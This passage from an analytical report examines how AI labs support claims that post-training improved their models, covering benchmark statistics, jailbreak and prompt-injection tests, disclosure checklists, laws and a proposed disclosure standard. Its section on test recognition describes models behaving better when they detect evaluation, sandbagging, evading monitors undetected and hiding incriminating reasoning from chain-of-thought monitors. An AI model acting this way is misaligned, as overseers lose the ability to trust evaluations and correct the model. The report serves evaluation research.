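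The choice of comparator strongly affects how large a gain looks. Claude Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries is 14 times lower than Sonnet 4.6's, but Sonnet 4.6 is an older model from Anthropic's mid-sized line. For coding and prompt injection, Digital Applied compares Fable 5 with the more recent Opus 4.8. Anthropic's June launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8", so this broader comparison showed no improvement. Both results can be true, since honesty in code summaries is a small part of behaviour, but a reader who saw only the 14-fold drop would overestimate how much Anthropic's best models had improved.

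The biology result comes from people working with the model. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. With so few participants, the 95% interval for that share is about 54% to 96%. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may save a lot of time on plans that would not work. Teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic notes was not necessarily caused by the model. A later model could therefore do better in this exercise just because Anthropic had fixed the tools.

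### A claim about post-training itself

OpenAI makes one unusually direct claim about post-training in the GPT-6 Astra card. It says it integrated new safety training for users under 18 into post-training, "creating a more robust foundation for teen safety". In support, it reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for this age group, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

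The two models differ in much more than this training. OpenAI also ran the tests with its protections for teenagers in place, and some of its safeguards for teenagers are outside the model. The results could therefore partly reflect a better filter.

Testing an earlier checkpoint might not settle the question either. If OpenAI mixed the new examples into the rest of post-training, no checkpoint exists from just before the model was trained on them. OpenAI would have to repeat at least part of post-training without those examples and compare the results. That is expensive for a frontier model, though OpenAI could get a rough answer by using a smaller model trained in the same way.

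### A test that could measure calibration

OpenAI could use one of the new tests in the GPT-6.2 card to measure calibration, because the model answers with probabilities. According to the test description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet made them public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

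Using unpublished results protects well against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. The card does give the test's size, which is too small for precise calibration figures. If a model made 21 independent predictions with a confidence of 0.7, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 10 points, so a gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be due to chance. Asking about several hypotheses per experiment would help only a little, because the answers would not be independent.

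### Tests built around earlier models' mistakes

The way a lab collects its test questions can favour the newer model. OpenAI built the main safety benchmark in the GPT-6 Astra card around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it selects for the older models' mistakes, not Astra's.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each mishandles 10% of conversations, and half of the conversations that one mishandles are also mishandled by the other. A lab then tests both on 1,000 conversations that the old model got wrong. If the old model repeats its mistakes, it scores 0% and the new one scores 50%. A test built from the new model's mistakes would show the same gap in the opposite direction. Real gaps will be smaller, because a model's answers vary and the old model would get some of the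 conversations right on a second attempt.

OpenAI discloses a problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks. The attacking models that wrote the prompts had instructions to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI writes that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the rates, which are useful but don't correct for how the prompts were selected.

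Another jailbreak test in the card largely avoids this bias, because its attackers probe each model over several turns and adapt to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement. The scoring is strict, since a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all of them. A model that resists each attempt with 99% probability would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

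OpenAI's largest relative gain in this area is on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so part of the gain may be specific to GPT-Red's methods. OpenAI also tested the model's resistance with an outside company, Gray Swan, and those tests are a useful check on that possibility.

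### Why the number of test items matters

Some claims in the cards omit basic details. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Suppose a hallucination rate falls from 10% to 8%. With 200 items per model, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.9 points and the drop could be noise, but with 5,000 items it is 0.6 points and the drop is very unlikely to be chance.

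Fortune also reported that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's scores around the time of the launch. Reuel and Hardy suggested that labs can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. They offered no proof that OpenAI had done so, and correcting a faulty test is a legitimate reason to change a score. A lab could remove the suspicion by publishing both scores and explaining what it changed.

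A result of 0% also needs a number of runs. If a model does something forbidden in none of *n* independent runs, the upper limit for its true rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

OpenAI's launch post reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra but omits the number of runs. The drop is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size. However, the number of runs matters to a company that wants to leave an agent working alone, because the company needs to know how rare the behaviour has become. If the behaviour never appeared in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%. With 1,000 runs, that limit falls to 0.3%.

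For the simulation with coding tasks, OpenAI gives the number of tasks, more than 54,000, but in its summary it reports only that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol received a flag on one task in 1,000, it had about 54 flags and Astra about 27, a difference of three standard errors. If Sol's rate was one in 10,000, the counts would be about five and three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

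### Long cards with few shared tests

Labs now publish so much that reading it is a serious task. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The average document is about 21,600 words long, but the system cards alone average about 30,700, or roughly two hours of reading. The team tried to fit the most useful parts of each document onto a trading card. The resulting site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now covers 28 models from nine labs, and 16 of those models come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

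The system cards are hard to compare because they serve different purposes. Some focus on benchmark scores, others on safety tests or the decision to release the model. Campsie and colleagues found that some report dozens of measured results and others only a few. Labs also keep creating new tests, so two cards that each report many results may have very few tests in common, as Baack and colleagues found with launch posts. Even when two labs use the same benchmark, they may choose different subsets of tasks, different software or a different amount of reasoning.

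Cards from the same lab can be hard to compare too. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. To follow a trend, a reader has to rely on the older models that OpenAI chose to retest. OpenAI does announce some of its changes. For example, it says it dropped two tests of prompt injection because recent models score near the maximum on them, so readers don't have to wonder whether it dropped them because of poor results.

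Google divides the material between short model cards and longer safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on model training and about five on one part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That balance makes sense in a report about dangerous uses, but a page leaves little room for results from different stages of training. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the shorter documents, listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released on November 18. Early users had to make decisions about the model without a card, though it may only have been late.

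### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Test settings can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games by playing them, compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

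The gap of almost 30 points is several times larger than the 5.2-point gain that OpenAI reported for the same model on Agents' Last Exam. It can also change how the model ranks against competitors. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore about 9 points behind Fable 5.2 when both models use the standard set-up, and 21 points ahead when only Fable 5.2 uses it.

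The choice of score affects comparisons with OpenAI's own earlier model just as much. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra is either 0.1 points better or almost 30 points worse, depending on which of its scores is used.

A customer who will run the model in OpenAI's own software may care most about the score from the adapted set-up, which is closer to what they will get, but someone comparing labs needs the score from the standard one. For a claim about training, the lab should preferably test both checkpoints in more than one set-up, as with the open models trained by RLVR.

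Labs often change the software and the model together. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, its software for coding agents, to make computer use faster. It reported that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark ran 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed the speedup to the model and the software combined. A fair test of the model alone would also run GPT-5.6 Sol in the updated software.

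Missing tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, with the caveat, according to Newsroom America, that Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. The fallback was probably used because Anthropic's additional safeguards prevent Fable from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Suppose the exam had 100 tasks and Fable passed 56 of the 91 that counted, or 61.5%. It would have scored 56% if it had failed the other nine and 65% if it had passed them. That 9-point range is wider than Astra's lead. On an exam with 1,000 tasks, the range would be only 0.9 points.

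### Independent reruns of the labs' scores

With so many ways to get a better number, labs might be expected to exaggerate routinely. The best available check suggests that they don't, at least on one well-known benchmark. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in science, with its own reruns. It took one model from each of eight developers:

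| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
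| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's, but the test was lenient enough that a lab could have overstated its score by 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, and still passed. Epoch's standard errors also appear to come mostly from the choice of questions, and that variation should largely cancel out when a lab and Epoch use the same questions. The raw differences, all under 3 points, are better evidence that the scores agree than the test is.

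Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch found, and the average excess across all seven was 1.1 points. This may be chance, or the labs may know better than Epoch which settings suit their models. The gap is too small to change anyone's view of a model. Despite the Arena episode, the reported score for Llama 4 Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch's.

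Epoch's check covers one benchmark and models from 2023 to 2025, so it doesn't include any of the six claims. Public multiple-choice tests are also among the easiest to rerun, and labs know that others will rerun them. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal coding tasks, so an exaggeration there would be harder to catch. Epoch's results are a good reason to trust the labs' scores on tests like GPQA Diamond, but a weaker reason to trust their internal results.

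### An accurate score with an unknown cause

Epoch's reruns confirm the scores but not their causes. To divide the credit for a gain between pre-training and post-training, a lab would need scores for combinations that it never releases. An invented example has four:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60% (the old product) | 63% |
| New base model | 70% | 78% (the new product) |

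Outsiders see only the 60% and the 78%. The new post-training adds 3 points to the old base model and 8 to the new one, perhaps because a stronger base model can learn more from the same training. The improvement in post-training therefore accounts for between 3 and 8 of the 18 points gained, depending on which base model the lab uses for the comparison. Even with perfect data, no one could give a single correct share without choosing a rule for dividing the 5 points that depend on both the new base model and the new post-training.

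Testing the new base model before any post-training would measure the effect of post-training as a whole. If the base model scored 50%, that effect would be 28 points, but most of it might come from methods that the lab had already used on the old model. To show that its new post-training method is better than its old one, the lab would have to apply the old method to the new base model, which usually means an extra training run.

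### When the model recognises the test

Tests of behaviour can mislead even with the right comparator, because a model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would. Clues can include an artificial scenario, an implausibly convenient temptation or a task that resembles known benchmarks. This affects chemistry questions much less, because detecting the test does not give the model the answer.

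A simple formula shows how awareness can imitate an improvement. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *t* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The lab measures

$$m = (1 - a)\,u + a\,t$$

Suppose the old model recognises 40% of the tests and the new one 80%. Both behave badly 10% of the time when they believe the situation is real and never when they recognise a test. The lab would measure bad behaviour in 6% of tests for the old model and 2% for the new one. It could truthfully report that bad behaviour in its tests had fallen by two-thirds, although the new model would behave no better than the old one in real use.

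Post-training may make a model more aware that it is being tested, since reinforcement learning gives it long practice on graded tasks. If so, testing checkpoints from before and after post-training would not remove the error. Outsiders who reran the tests on both would measure the same false improvement.

OpenAI's drop from 48% to 0% is hard to explain by awareness alone. *GPT-6 Astra* would have had to recognise the test in nearly every run and behave well each time. This is demanding but possible, because runs of the same test contain the same clues and Mowshowitz considers the model highly aware of evaluations. Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, after which it also tightened its controls on training and testing. Six days after publishing the card, it revised the text to clarify how the test relates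 to the model's training and which of its alignment tests it had built only afterwards. If a model was trained on similar situations, a score of 0% is weaker evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Labs can look for test awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The GPT-6 Astra card uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. If the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Verbalized metagaming covers only written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing this down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to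 include incriminating information in it. The number of written remarks about testing could therefore fall while awareness rises.

OpenAI reported more visible signs that GPT-6.2 Astra was aware of being tested than it had for GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more aware model mean OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if awareness makes the model behave better in these tests, which is plausible. A lab could measure this effect by running the same scenarios with the clues removed, or with a false assurance that the situation is real, and comparing the rates of misbehavior.

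Evaluation awareness can also lower scores on tests of ability, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform without detection. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. Mowshowitz raises sandbagging as a possible reason, but noise or a real loss of skill would explain a small drop equally well. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon considers evaluation awareness and sandbagging together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

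Tasks from real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do, which makes the simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks some of OpenAI's best evidence that behaviour improved. Its weakness is that the monitor that raised the flags may have relied on the chain of thought, in which case a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags for the same actions. OpenAI could test this by having reviewers judge a random sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning or knowing which model took them.

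## Existing reporting standards and legal duties for AI developers

System cards omit many details, such as the number of test items or runs, because labs decide for themselves what to include. Researchers have proposed several checklists to change this, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws on documenting the largest models. None of these checklists or laws was written for claims about post-training, but parts of them apply.

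### STREAM, a checklist for tests of dangerous abilities

The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), sets out what developers should report, but only for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Like CONSORT, the checklist for medical trials, it covers only the reporting, so a developer can run a badly flawed test and still meet the standard if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

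STREAM has 28 items in six groups:

| Group | Items | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, how people or a model graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
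| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time for review, any disagreements |

Each item earns half a point for meeting a minimum level and one point for meeting a full-credit level. For the margin of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or standard error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer that used only part of a longer test meets the minimum by giving the number of questions it used. For full credit, it must also give the length of the original test and explain how it chose the questions. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit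 on every item.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out details that could help people build weapons or defeat safeguards. It doesn't lose credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and confirms this in the report. That party then provides a statement about the withheld information, which STREAM calls an attestation. McCaslin and colleagues also don't want to force companies to reveal proprietary methods, so the same arrangement could in principle cover a secret post-training method.

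An outside party's attestation doesn't let readers check the detail themselves, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone. Its value depends on what the outside party did. A statement that an institute received a description of the prompts is much weaker than one that it reran the test with the prompts.

Two of the items come close to requiring the comparison that a post-training claim needs. The developer must state which versions of the model it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, the developer must estimate how their abilities differ from the released model's to receive full credit. It must also report results under other important conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, or state that it ran no such tests.

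The difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards may not isolate the effect of safety training. In two tests in OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that extra fine-tuning to make the model answer every request may have reduced its abilities. If so, the version without safeguards is not simply the model before safety training, and the difference in scores also reflects the extra fine-tuning.

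### The trial on three system cards

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, applied the checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three cards were published before the checklist. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment, which is a useful check because they were applying their own standard.

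The team counted 23 items instead of 28, probably because some items are alternatives. Three items apply only to tests with human graders, and three others only to tests with automated graders. Another three apply only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one. A test with human graders and a human baseline therefore needs 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 items.

Of the 23 items, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one card for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

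The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three cards, and the reporting of any single test was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published too little to grade, or no card at all.

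All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

The answer format can also affect scores on that test. OpenAI had the models pick a single answer to each question, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct options. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling. The 9-point gap in the harder format would exceed 1.96 unpaired standard errors if the test had about 225 questions or more.

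This was hardly OpenAI's fault, since it had disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. But someone who read only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Missing a gain is the more worrying mistake in a safety test, because the developer may then apply too few safeguards.

Weak support for claims extends beyond large labs. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of all the claims, and 26.3% of those about safety, were well supported.

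### Schemes for evaluations in general

STREAM doesn't cover mathematics, coding or most of the other abilities that labs say post-training improved. Several newer schemes are broader. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published results and flags missing information, so that developers don't have another form to fill in. Reuel is one of the two researchers who criticised the GPT-6 Astra card for its lack of detail.

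Their collection has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, most often the token limit or the temperature. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software didn't process, so the 0% figure probably understates how much developers disclose. The collection also has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, which is empty for every benchmark.

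Evaluation Cards have no pass mark. A developer may leave any field blank and may also omit the number of training runs or variants behind a result.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a different proposal with a confusingly similar name, presents a short summary table of a model's abilities and safety results. One of its examples shows why a field for the training stage would be useful. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists a score of 81.2% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. That would be remarkable for a base model, so the scores probably belong to the post-trained version. If so, the card lists the post-trained model's scores under the base model's name, and a claim about post-training needs to distinguish the two.

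In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test language models. They found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Item 6 of the checklist covers the comparator, including its version, and item 12 covers the number of runs per question.

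Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that fail any of three core items on their checklist: the exact model version, the reasoning mode, and whether the paper's claims fit the model tested. The comparator is not a core item. The checklist is still a proposal, and its separate specification bases rejection instead on the model version and the test date.

### Registering a plan for AI tests

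*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) comes closest to preregistration, medicine's remedy for selective reporting. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. At the end of the third phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They may change course or explore the data as long as they disclose it.

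Carro and colleagues criticise recent system cards for giving very little information on whether the lab ran benchmarks that it did not report. A registered plan would partly solve this, because readers could check the report against it, as the COMPare team did with medical trials. An audit by Gringras and Salahshoor shows how this can work in AI research. Their paper lists several analyses that they had included in their registered plan but did not report, including one of how far the results depended on their analytical choices.

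PREP-Eval has an important loophole for labs, because the plan may stay private and then only the people who receive it can make the comparison. A lab that tests its model throughout training would also need to decide which tests belong in the plan. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will guide development and which the lab will save for the finished model, much as Ai2 did with Tülu 3.

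### Government guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmark tests and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The comment period ended on March 31. In July the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers choosing evaluations that fit their objectives, designing a protocol and running the tests.

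Canada's industry department, ISED, belongs to the same network and has published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends disclosing the model version, settings, confidence intervals and any conflicts of interest. It gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the second model may not be better.

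That is right for 100 questions, but requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test in general. With 1,000 questions, the interval for a score of 83% would be 80.7% to 85.3%, and for 87% it would be 84.9% to 89.1%. These overlap slightly, although the difference is 2.5 times its unpaired standard error. A claim about a gain therefore needs an interval for the gain. STREAM and the Canadian advice call for intervals around each score, which aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error.

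The table compares the schemes on three disclosures that bear directly on claims about post-training:

| Scheme | Comparison before and after training | Number of variants tried | Tests run but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Not required, though results with and without safeguards may come close | Not required | Not required |
| Evaluation Cards | Not required | Not required | Not required |
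| VERSIO-AI | Not required, but the paper must identify any comparator | Not required | Not required |
| PREP-Eval | Only if the evaluators include it in their plan | Only if the evaluators include it in their plan | Readers can spot planned tests that are missing, if the plan is public |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Not required, as the guide is voluntary | Not required | Not required |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

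All of these schemes are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is legally binding. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with an extra year for models already on the market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

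A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and on its evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, this includes a description of alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. The developer must give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, or to national authorities on request, but the public has no right to see it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

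The public gets only a summary of the training content, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. The official template for this summary covers data from every stage, including post-training. But it sorts the data by origin, such as web crawls, user data or synthetic data, so a developer can complete the template without showing which data it used at each stage.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary, recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties. Its documentation form has fields for the main stages of training, the methods, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. The form shows which entries are for the authorities and which are also for companies that build on the model. Developers who sign the Code agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. Medical registries also keep old entries,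 but they make them public.

For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report. It contains the results of their risk evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describes how the model's training and abilities differ from those of the developer's other models. The regulator therefore gets more detail on training than a launch post has, but signatories do not have to compare two checkpoints of the same model.

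Signatories also plan lighter evaluations during development, and the Code lets them choose when to run these. A developer that ran the same evaluation before and after post-training would have the right data for a causal claim, at least about dangerous abilities. Signatories need only publish a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Dhar and colleagues propose including the resulting evidence in public reports, which would go further than the Act.

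### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

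The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A large developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about mathematics scores, calibration or sycophancy. It may also redact trade secrets, as long as it describes the nature of the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

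New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Law | What the public gets | What only the authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; for models with systemic risk, a summary of the Model Report where necessary | Technical documentation on request; the full Model Report; reports of serious incidents |
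| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California | Incident reports |

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a model and evaluate it, so the Commission could rerun a developer's tests on the released version. It is less clear whether the Commission could also demand the checkpoint from before post-training, which the developer may not have kept.

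General rules on advertising also apply to AI companies. The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis before making objective claims about a product. SB 53 specifically bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies can face penalties for false claims under these rules, but they don't have to publish the evidence for their claims.

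### What no rule covers

OpenAI's claim in the GPT-6 Astra card that new post-training made the model safer for teenagers shows how much the rules don't cover. STREAM doesn't apply because the claim isn't about chemical or biological weapons. VERSIO-AI would cover the choice of comparator if the card were an academic paper, though OpenAI already names the comparator as GPT-5.6 Sol. California's law doesn't apply to this kind of harm. The AI Office could request documentation of the training but could not publish OpenAI's trade secrets.

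OpenAI could follow all these rules without testing a version of the model that lacked the new training. It would not have to state how many versions of the training it tried, or whether it omitted other tests it ran for this age group. A public PREP-Eval plan could reveal some of the omitted tests, but no law requires one.

The laws also require little reporting on side effects outside their lists of serious risks. The extreme flattery introduced by the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A regulator might argue that it counts as harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks in the EU's Code, but the Code was written with more deliberate influence in mind. For most changes in a model's personality, a developer can still announce the improvements without stating which side effects it looked for.

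## A minimum disclosure standard, and the objections to it

Five gaps recur in the cases from GPT-4 in 2023 to the system cards of 2026. For each gap, at least one lab or research team has also done better:

| Gap | Example | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| No test of the same model before and after training | The improvement claims of 2026, which compare one product with another | OpenAI, with GPT-4's exam scores |
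| Settings that suit only one of the two models | The 2025 papers on RLVR whose "before" scores were too low | Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model |
| No margin of error | The serious flags in GPT-6 Astra's coding simulation | OpenAI, with the jailbreak results in the same card |
| Selection among variants or tests | Meta's private variants before the launch of Llama 4 | Ai2, which saved some of Tülu 3's tests for the end |
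| Side effects missing from the announcement | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | OpenAI, in the GPT-5 system card |

In most of these cases, the lab had the missing information or could easily have produced it. The exception is the GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI had no sycophancy score to disclose, so a standard should also require labs to list the side effects they looked for.

### The ten items

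The standard would apply only when a lab claims that post-training changed a model.

1. Identify the checkpoints before and after the training, and the released model. The lab can publish a cryptographic hash of each, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, so an evaluator can later confirm that it has the right checkpoint. If the tested model differs from the released one, the lab explains how. Some outside evaluators already follow a similar rule. SecureBio assesses versions that are as close as possible to the configuration the lab will release.
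2. Name the training stages between the two checkpoints, in order, and anything else that changed, such as the system prompt or a filter. Otherwise readers may credit reinforcement learning with an effect of SFT.
3. Publish the test settings, and put equal effort into both checkpoints. The lab tries the same number of prompts on each checkpoint with practice questions, then tests both checkpoints with both winning prompts.
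4. Give the number of questions and runs, and a paired margin of error for the gain. The lab should publish the interval as well as the verdict, because readers may want a stricter threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on how AI affects people's work, uses p = 0.005 for new causal claims, which corresponds to 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. If 25 of 500 answers improve and 10 get worse, the gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so it passes the usual test and fails the stricter one.
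5. List the planned tests, with a date before the final round of testing, and log every change. The list should mark the tests that the team had already used during development.
6. State how many variants the lab tried, since the best of many tends to look better than it is. The count includes every version whose score on the reported test the lab saw before choosing.
7. Release the item-level results or lodge them with a third party, so that someone outside the lab can recompute the gain.
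8. Report calibration before and after training if the claim is about reliability. A model can give more right answers and also become more overconfident about its wrong ones. The lab states how it measured confidence and set the bins, and adds a Brier score.
9. Check the post-training data for test questions, because leaks there raise only the later score. The lab reports how it searched, how many questions it found, and the gain without them. It also discloses whether it used the test's scoring method as a reward in training.
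10. Report known regressions and corrections in the same document as the improvements. The lab lists the side effects it tested for, and for each corrected score gives the old figure, the new one and the reason.

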